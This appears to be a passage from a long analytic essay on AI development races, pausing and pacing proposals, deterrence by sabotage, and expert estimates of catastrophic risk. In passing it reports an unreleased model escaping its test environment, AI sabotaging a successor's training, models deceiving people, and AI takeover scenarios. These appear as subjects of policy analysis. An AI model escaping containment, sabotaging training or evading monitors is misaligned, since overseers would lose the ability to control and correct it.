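*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

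A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. The cost is a disaster in some of the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

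s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. No team wants that outcome, but a team that took more care alone would mostly just lose. The table gives the chance of disaster that the model implies at μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's ability | They know only their own | They know everyone's |
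|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because each team has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose by taking risks that would make a win unsafe. The exception is when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, more teams make it more likely that the winner is very able and doesn't need to take risks.

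Knowledge of the teams' abilities does harm because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners would help them win. If everyone's ability is public and enmity is at its maximum, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. A team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent risk of disaster, because if it were any more careful, the second team could overtake it by dropping all precautions.

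*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this mechanism some support. Participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and they also reacted to their opponent's last move. People responded to their position in the race as well as to the risk itself, though a game cannot show how far a real company would go.

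### Companies that would rather not race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from reaching human-level AI.

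An example with invented numbers shows how that is possible. Suppose four firms are racing, the race has a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a fifth firm counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. If the fifth firm stays out, it expects to lose 30. If it joins without changing the risk, it has a one-in-five chance of winning a prize worth 40, provided no catastrophe happens. That chance is worth 5.6, which reduces its expected loss to 24.4. It therefore joins, even though all five firms would have been better off with no race.

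This helps explain why company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also complicates the idea of slowing a race by limiting computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, but when there are few firms, it also makes the result safer because they spend some of the extra on safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* also reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which bears on the "someone worse" argument.

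How much rivals would slow down is less certain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies going from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If all three had to follow the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6 percent. When only one company adopts that pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so much of the danger remains.

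The 75 percent is an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between the risk figures is more informative than the figures themselves. Most of the difference comes from competition for commercial leadership. If being a month ahead no longer improved a company's chance of winning the market, the risk would fall to about 12 percent, even though each company would still ignore most of the harm it did to others. Gan also notes that the safety accord six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't reduce this incentive.

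### When rivals can see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. If they meant it, each would rather stop if the others did, so the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do.

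In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The firms can develop AI faster than that, but whenever the leading system gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Pacing means keeping AI development level with safety knowledge.

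Take a case in which a year of racing raises a firm's profits by 10 percent, a year of racing by its rival lowers them by 5 percent, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. For simplicity, the yearly chance of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety they are. The model then gives three results:

| Yearly chance of disaster while ahead of safety | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | They cannot sustain pacing, so they race |
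| 2.5% to 5% | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects |
| Above 5% | They can pace, and all-out racing is no longer stable |

These firms would race at a yearly risk of 2 percent, which adds up to 33 percent over twenty years. Self-interest can therefore restrain them, but only when the risk is well above what most people would accept, because the firms count only their own lost profits.

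In the middle range, pacing works because each firm would respond to cheating by racing. Secrecy weakens this threat, since a firm that hides its best models can build a lead before the others react. On the same figures, with profits discounted at 10 percent a year and a 2.6 percent chance of disaster, the firms can sustain pacing only if they see each other's new systems within about six and a half months. If the chance of disaster is 3 percent, they can tolerate a delay of nearly three years.

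Knowing how able a rival is and knowing what it is doing can have opposite effects on how dangerous a race is. In the older model, knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams choose once and cannot react, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. If teams can react, seeing a rival slow down gives them a reason to slow down too.

Even the second kind of knowledge can do harm in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where a firm that stops can never restart. If firms detect a rival's stop very slowly, they may race until disaster. They may also fear that the rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When that fear is strong, they always race until disaster, and when it is weak, they very probably don't. When it is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm waits for the other to stop first instead of stopping at once.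 Much faster detection solves the problem.

### The most optimistic party decides

Having several developers raises the risk even without a race for profit. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take an action alone. If each follows their own judgement, the action will happen more often than is good for the group. An EA Forum entry gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

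Suppose a push to trigger the Singularity is dangerous, and five parties each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With twenty parties, it is 88 percent.

The party that goes ahead is also likely to be the most mistaken. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have overpaid because everyone else thought the item was worth less. If one company considers a push safe and four equally well-informed companies don't, it should treat their disagreement as evidence against its view.

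Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone. To follow it, the parties could talk before acting, vote, or defer to what most of the others think. Voting makes a large difference in the example, but the rule must not be too strict. The last column assumes that the push is good and that each party has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous.

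| Approval needed | Chance of allowing a dangerous push | Chance of blocking a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

If every party has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and it could block a technology that would save a great many lives. A majority vote guards against both proceeding when it is unsafe and holding back when it is safe, but only if the parties' errors are independent. AI companies, however, use similar tests and read the same research. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would be wrong together 10 percent of the time, and voting would not lower that rate.

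The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't bear out their principle. That is a fair objection to a general rule, since many useful things began with someone ignoring the majority. It has less force for a push that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. A bigger difficulty is that the principle binds only those who accept it. The argument for going first still applies to a company that expects some rival to misjudge the danger and ignore the vote.

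### Three dangers of a race between countries

The rival in that argument is usually China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an American attempt to reach superintelligence first would risk losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI.

At most one country can win the race, and it may not be the one that started it. If America's racing makes China hurry when it otherwise wouldn't, America could cause the defeat it fears.

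Rivalry over AI could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a country falling behind might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe they would win. A country that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage might attack while it still could. Taiwan, whose status China disputes, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives the rivals another reason to fight over it.

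Rendall and his co-authors don't think a preventive attack is certain, or even easy to imagine between two nuclear powers. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. That would make them less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to take precautions against it.

Loss of control is the danger that earlier arms races didn't have. A race would leave less time for alignment research, take money and staff away from it, and encourage secrecy, which would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. Neither country would gain anything by winning if it then lost control of the system.

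Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose growth model favours faster progress, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted America to race so that it would be far enough ahead to slow down at the critical moment and work on alignment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This is a better argument than one for simply going first, because it includes a reason to stop. The older race model also supports it up to a point, since the further ahead a leader is, the more precautions it can take without being overtaken.

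Rendall and his co-authors reply that the plan requires China not to attack while America develops superintelligence, and then to submit to America's terms. It also requires an American government that would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The last point seems the most damaging. A lead improves safety only if those who hold it slow down, and people who have just won a race by treating every month as decisive may find that hard.

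### How far ahead America is, and whether China is racing

In September 2026, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said America was ahead of China and everyone else and would stay ahead. Outsiders would find this boast hard to check, because companies' best models may be unreleased, as METR found at Anthropic. A lead could shrink quickly if China stole the methods or the models.

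American policy doesn't fit the idea that the race to superintelligence will decide everything. The government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and it allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help build one.

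Rendall and his co-authors also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which profit from light regulation.

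This is a good reason not to treat it as established that China is racing to build superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence against a secret government programme, since Rendall and his co-authors limit their claim to what China does in public. Chinese companies could also drift into building superintelligence without any government plan, as American ones might.

An American company's closest rivals may also be American. Fear of China is a poor reason to race against those rivals, because the US government could restrain all the American companies.

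A country can also make a rival less dangerous by sharing its alignment methods, without having to get ahead of it. Each country has a reason to do this, because none wants another to lose control of a superintelligence. America did something similar in the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the earlier example, shared safety work that cut the rival's risk from 30 to 20 percent would remove the case for pushing first. But some safety methods also make AI more useful, so sharing them might help the rival go faster.

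### Sabotage as a deterrent

Rivals might stop a country that tried to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains that a country that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, which threatens its rivals, or lose control, which threatens everyone. Either way, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks on its data centres. If every country knows this, the threat of sabotage alone might keep them all from trying.

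If the theory is right, it undermines the "someone worse" argument in two ways. A country that pushed for a Singularity would invite an attack, and a country that feared a reckless rival could sabotage the rival's project instead of racing it.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rendall and his co-authors consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme, and bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons could start the war everyone wants to avoid. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that the theory doesn't lead to a stable equilibrium, and that uncertainty about when a rival would strike makes miscalculation more likely. A self-improvement loop may be harder to recognise than a nuclear attack, since from outside it could look like a company's ordinary work.

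Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. On this view, threats of sabotage will come whether or not anyone adopts the theory, and governments should make them less likely to end in war. This is a reasonable answer to people who reject deterrence as too dangerous, but it doesn't show that a threatened country would act in time.

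Whether a threatened country sabotaged a rival's project would depend on how close it thought the rival was to success. For example, sabotage might have a 60 percent chance of stopping the project and a 10 percent chance of starting a war that the country considers as bad as the project's success. If the country thinks the project has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, sabotage lowers its total risk from 50 to 28 percent. If it thinks the chance is only 5 percent, sabotage raises the risk from 5 to about 12 percent, so the country waits for better evidence. That evidence may come too late if the rival's research is speeding up.

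## Slower pushes, pauses and bans

A country that fears a rival's push has alternatives to racing and sabotage. The two countries could agree to stop or slow down, and either government could slow its own companies without waiting for the other. There are many options between rushing towards a Singularity and giving up superintelligence for good. They differ mainly in what they restrict, who checks that people comply, and what would end the restriction.

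### A worldwide halt

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, so every country has to stop trying to build it. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, published a draft treaty for such a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would have governments limit the computing power used to train any one model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

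| Computing power for one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and under monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Companies could therefore keep using existing models but could not train new ones on a similar scale. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a facility that inspectors monitor.

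A limit on the computing power used in training weakens every year if research continues. If the computing power needed for the same ability keeps falling to a third each year, then after five years a training run at the limit would match one that needs about 240 times as much computing power today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms. Inspectors can count chips, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers, but they would depend on interviews and whistleblowers to catch forbidden research, because an algorithm can fit in a researcher's head.

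The United States and China would jointly govern the agreement, and each would independently verify the other's compliance. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary. The halt would end when developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Partial halts would be much shorter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If America and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

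They admit that governments lack the political will for such a treaty, and that it would mean forgoing some of AI's benefits, giving up America's lead and opening some new routes to authoritarian rule. But if alignment needs decades of work, none of the milder proposals would allow enough time.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* also starts with an international agreement, but its aim is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI ability without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A later post from the project, *How to pace the US frontier*, says that under the plan governments convert data centres so that the chips can run existing models but not train new ones. Companies must also publish all their AI research, which makes cheating easier to spot and gives them less reason to work on new abilities, because their rivals would get the results for free.

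### What people inside the companies asked for

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research.

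The letter would not restrict anything by itself. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign it without believing it was time to slow down. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many employees expect to need a way to slow AI development, but weaker evidence that they would use it. According to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI replied that AI development might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* quotes Google as saying only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

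Amodei went further in September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third is an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that their compliance can be verified.

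When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, Amodei saw little sense in it because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thought studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and Amodei now believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He would use it for alignment, testing, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and running the companies more carefully, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

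This is a good argument about laboratory work, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to write laws and learn to monitor chips. The employees' letter shows that such tools were still missing three years later. A company could also use this argument to put off a pause indefinitely, because each year's models will teach researchers more than the previous year's.

### What the companies have done since

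*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI's own account dates the training pause to September. After Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk supported pacing too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not slow recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies.

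On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team test the monitoring, bring in an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

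Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted one of 14 days. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues.

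In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. If each new model had to wait 14 days, the waits would total 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, about the amount of time Amodei says would help. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because older models could continue the research while the new one waited.

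Häggström would also reject the longer wait. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than slow down. Whether he is right depends on whether safety work makes steady progress. If it does, a slower approach gives researchers time to work out where the danger lies. If it makes no progress, they only reach the danger later.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The post still accepts that the delay was real, because the company had mentioned one in its stock-market prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to start, and which research counts as safety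 work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

Embedded evaluators could check such promises. However, Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them fully employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei, who is proposing the rules, runs the company that is winning the race. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants a law and says that nobody should rely entirely on self-regulation.

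Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's first essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Amodei still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody, since only the first of these reasons depends on rivals.

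OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day, is similarly mixed. The company wants limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

### Four ways to slow a company

A week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project set out four rules that the US government could impose on American companies. It regards them as tentative.

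| Rule | What companies would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all computing power to serve customers | Companies could store up data for later training |
| Minimum shares | Use at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the time gained comes early, when it is worth less |
| Older models | Do AI research only with models at least nine months old | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
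| Risk cap | Keep the chance of existential catastrophe below, say, 1% a month | Nobody can measure that chance |

The safety research has to be public because auditors would struggle to tell it from research that makes AI more capable. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would pay for the work and then have to share the results with its competitors. The rule about older models would delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage its successor's training, and it would let the public use each model before that model did any AI research.

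The group prefers the risk cap if assessors can make it work, because it slows companies only when they are doing something dangerous. For instance, a company could go faster by using a safer but less efficient design. But companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of computing power leave less room for this kind of pressure and punishment.

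Its numerical example starts when AI can fully automate programming, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. At full speed, companies would take another 18 months to build AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, and the risk of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75 percent. A risk cap might lower that risk to about 40 percent while keeping America ahead of China. Spread over three companies, a 40 percent total is roughly 1 percent per company per month.

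A monthly cap on risk limits the total only if something also limits the number of months. If the period still lasts 18 months, three companies each running a 1 percent risk a month produce a total risk of about 42 percent, since 1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 0.42. If the cap slows the companies down and the period lasts 30 months, the same monthly risk could add up to about 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent over 30 months, each company would have to average just under 0.6 percent a month.

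Even a 1 percent risk per month is extremely high by ordinary standards. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that per hour. The AI Futures Project accepts this, but fears that companies would struggle to keep the risk even that low during an intelligence explosion.

American rules could last only as long as America's lead, because the government would relax them if China came close to overtaking. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if America halted, twice MIRI's estimate, because much Chinese progress relies on American models and methods. The group is confident that strict pacing should start around the time of the Automated Coder, but its members disagree about starting now. Their median forecasts for the Automated Coder fell between 2027 and 2030. Fist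 and Khan of the Institute for Progress would also wait for a threshold, with governments stepping in only if automated AI research became too dangerous.

### Whether a risk cap and a deadline can both hold

A government that slowed its companies would want to promise that the danger will never get too high and that the delay will never be long enough for a rival to take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models when it could keep both promises. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured, so Gan fits the model to the AI Futures Project's example.

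The hazard at any time depends on how capable the AI is, how fast developers are improving it, and how much they know about safety:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves each time S grows by 0.69. State hazard and step hazard both rise steeply as AI improves, so at full speed three quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months.

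Gan sets the cap at about 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times to reach the cap. At full speed, companies use 5 percent of their computing power for safety research, and each month of that research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Using all of their computing power would multiply the effort by twenty but build knowledge only 2.7 times as fast, because returns diminish. Each halving would then take 2.9 months, and reaching the cap would take about 17 months.

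The deadline allows a year's delay on top of the original 18 months, for a total of 30. The learning takes 17 months at Gan's fitted value for the productivity of safety research, so it would finish in time. If productivity were below about 57 percent of that value, the learning would take more than 30 months.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with the fitted value | Shortest time to learn enough | Can the government keep both promises? |
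|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 months | Yes |
| 69% | 25 months | Yes, but only just with Gan's method |
| 60% | 29 months | Unknown |
| 50% | 34 months | No |

The third row is uncertain because the shortest time assumes that companies do only safety research, but they also have to build the AI. Gan's method for doing both starts with a year in which all computing power goes to safety. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the amount that was half of the total at the start is an eighth of it by the end. Companies can then use that eighth to follow their original schedule one year late, and put the other seven eighths into safety.

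This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the fitted value. At that level, the total risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the original full-speed case. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose all the value of AI services over two years. Over five years they lose only 13 percent, because AI and the supply of chips keep improving in the model and most of the value comes near the end. If the government knew that research was as productive as the fitted value, the version with the smallest loss would need only seven and a half months of learning, and customers would lose 4.1 percent.

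Few companies could survive 30 months without customers unless someone else funded them. The model also assumes that companies obey the rules and that knowledge gained from early systems still applies to later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes outdated, Gan's method requires research to be more productive than the fitted value.

The 8 percent is not a forecast, since it rests on inputs that Gan writes "are not estimates". The fitted productivity comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation, which Gan represents as a year's pause, would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If the same pause would lower it only to 60 percent, refitting the model with the same cap gives a shortest time of more than 31 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises. Other forecasters put the risk at full speed far below 75 percent, which would make both the danger and the matching cap smaller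 but leave the required productivity unchanged.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom's paper on timing lists ways a pause could do harm. For example, a pause might come too early and use up public patience or a lead over rivals before researchers have anything useful to study. Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much pausing too early would raise the risk. If early knowledge keeps its value, a year's pause is best right at the start and, with research computing power moved to safety, lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If instead half of early knowledge goes out of date and, as AI improves, safety research becomes three times as productive, the best time to pause is about nine months in, but waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

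A late pause can be worse than none. In the model, pausing after about month 17 of the 18 raises the risk even if all the freed computing power goes to safety, because the existing system is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. A government that waits for the perfect moment might also change its mind, or recognise the moment only after it has passed. Pausing too early therefore looks better than pausing too late, at least once AI can do all the programming, which is where the model begins.

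The benefit of a pause also depends on how companies use their computing power during it. At the start of Gan's scenario, a month's pause prevents more than four times as much danger if research computing power moves to safety as it does if all computing power goes to serving customers. The AI Futures Project's simplest rule would send it all to customers. The project chose that rule because auditors could enforce it at short notice, and plans to replace it soon.

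Another worry is that research would move underground or into the armed forces, where outside evaluators would probably never see it. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which intelligence agencies could trace through purchases, power consumption and informants. That is fairly convincing for large training runs, but less so for work on algorithms. Cheating would be hardest to stop if it were done by one of the two governments in charge of the agreement, though the other would at least be looking for it. A law that applied only to companies would not cover a military project.

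A pause can also create an overhang, in which unused computing power and methods build up and allow a sudden jump when the pause ends. If computing power keeps doubling every six months, companies would end a two-year pause with 16 times as much as they had at the start. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power for research doubles the speed of research. A one-year pause that starts six weeks in leaves a 20 percent risk if companies then go back to spending half of their computing power on making AI more capable. The pause that leaves a 15 percent risk starts slightly earlier, and companies keep to their old pace afterwards. Overhang removes part of the benefit in this case, but the pause is still far better than full speed.

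The danger grows with the length of the pause, so it is worst when an international agreement lasts for years and then collapses. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would put the stored chips at risk if the agreement broke down. This might prevent the jump, but countries would have to accept a threat to some of their most valuable property. It would be simpler to limit the speed of development after the pause as well, but that requires the agreement to survive.

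Enforcement could become harsh. Inspectors would question scientists about their research, and the coalition could disrupt projects in countries that never agreed to stop. Scher and colleagues think their treaty carries less authoritarian risk than the present course, in which AI could become a tool of repression. The limit of 16 chips would not affect ordinary computer users. But if algorithms improved despite the ban, smaller collections of chips would become dangerous, and governments would have to lower the limit and monitor more people. The milder American rules would need auditors in only a handful of companies.

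Finally, a pause might never end. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. Researchers who cannot agree whether superintelligence means almost certain death may never reach that consensus. Meanwhile, background hazards and ordinary deaths would continue. A deadline like Gan's would prevent an endless wait, but it would arrive whether or not the safety research had succeeded. Under a risk cap, companies could go ahead once assessors judged the danger low enough, but cautious assessors could delay that indefinitely. The voluntary delays of 2026 are more likely to end too soon, because the companies have rivals close behind them.

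## Choosing when nobody knows the odds

To judge whether an attempt to trigger a Singularity was safe enough, assessors would need some idea of the odds of catastrophe. Published estimates range from about one in a thousand to near certainty, and many of the people who hold them have heard the other side's arguments at length.

### How far apart the estimates are

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Researchers were asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. Depending on the question's wording,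 38 to 51 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey in which the median estimate was 10 percent, with a quarter of researchers giving 1 percent or less and a quarter giving 25 percent or more. Hanania doesn't name the survey, but it is probably the next round of the same series. AI Impacts' *FAQ* confirms that there was a 2024 round, and in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI gives 10 percent as the group's median. The median may therefore have doubled in about a year, unless the wording changed.

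*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the newest large panel's estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate is 2 percent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10 percent if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both intellectual and physical tasks. This comparison is the closest any survey comes to measuring the added risk of a deliberate push, but it isn't the same thing, because a world with fast progress might differ from a slow one in other ways, and the question leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die.

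In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about self-improving AI. About 30 percent found it very plausible that such a system would become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Yet nearly 70 percent thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough, as Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports.

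Individual estimates range more widely. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said in September that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the same risk above 10 percent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he was speaking for himself and considers the risk from today's models low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at more than 95 percent and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent. At the other end, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the danger of an AI takeover and worries more about a few companies controlling AI.

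| Who | What the estimate covers | Chance | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
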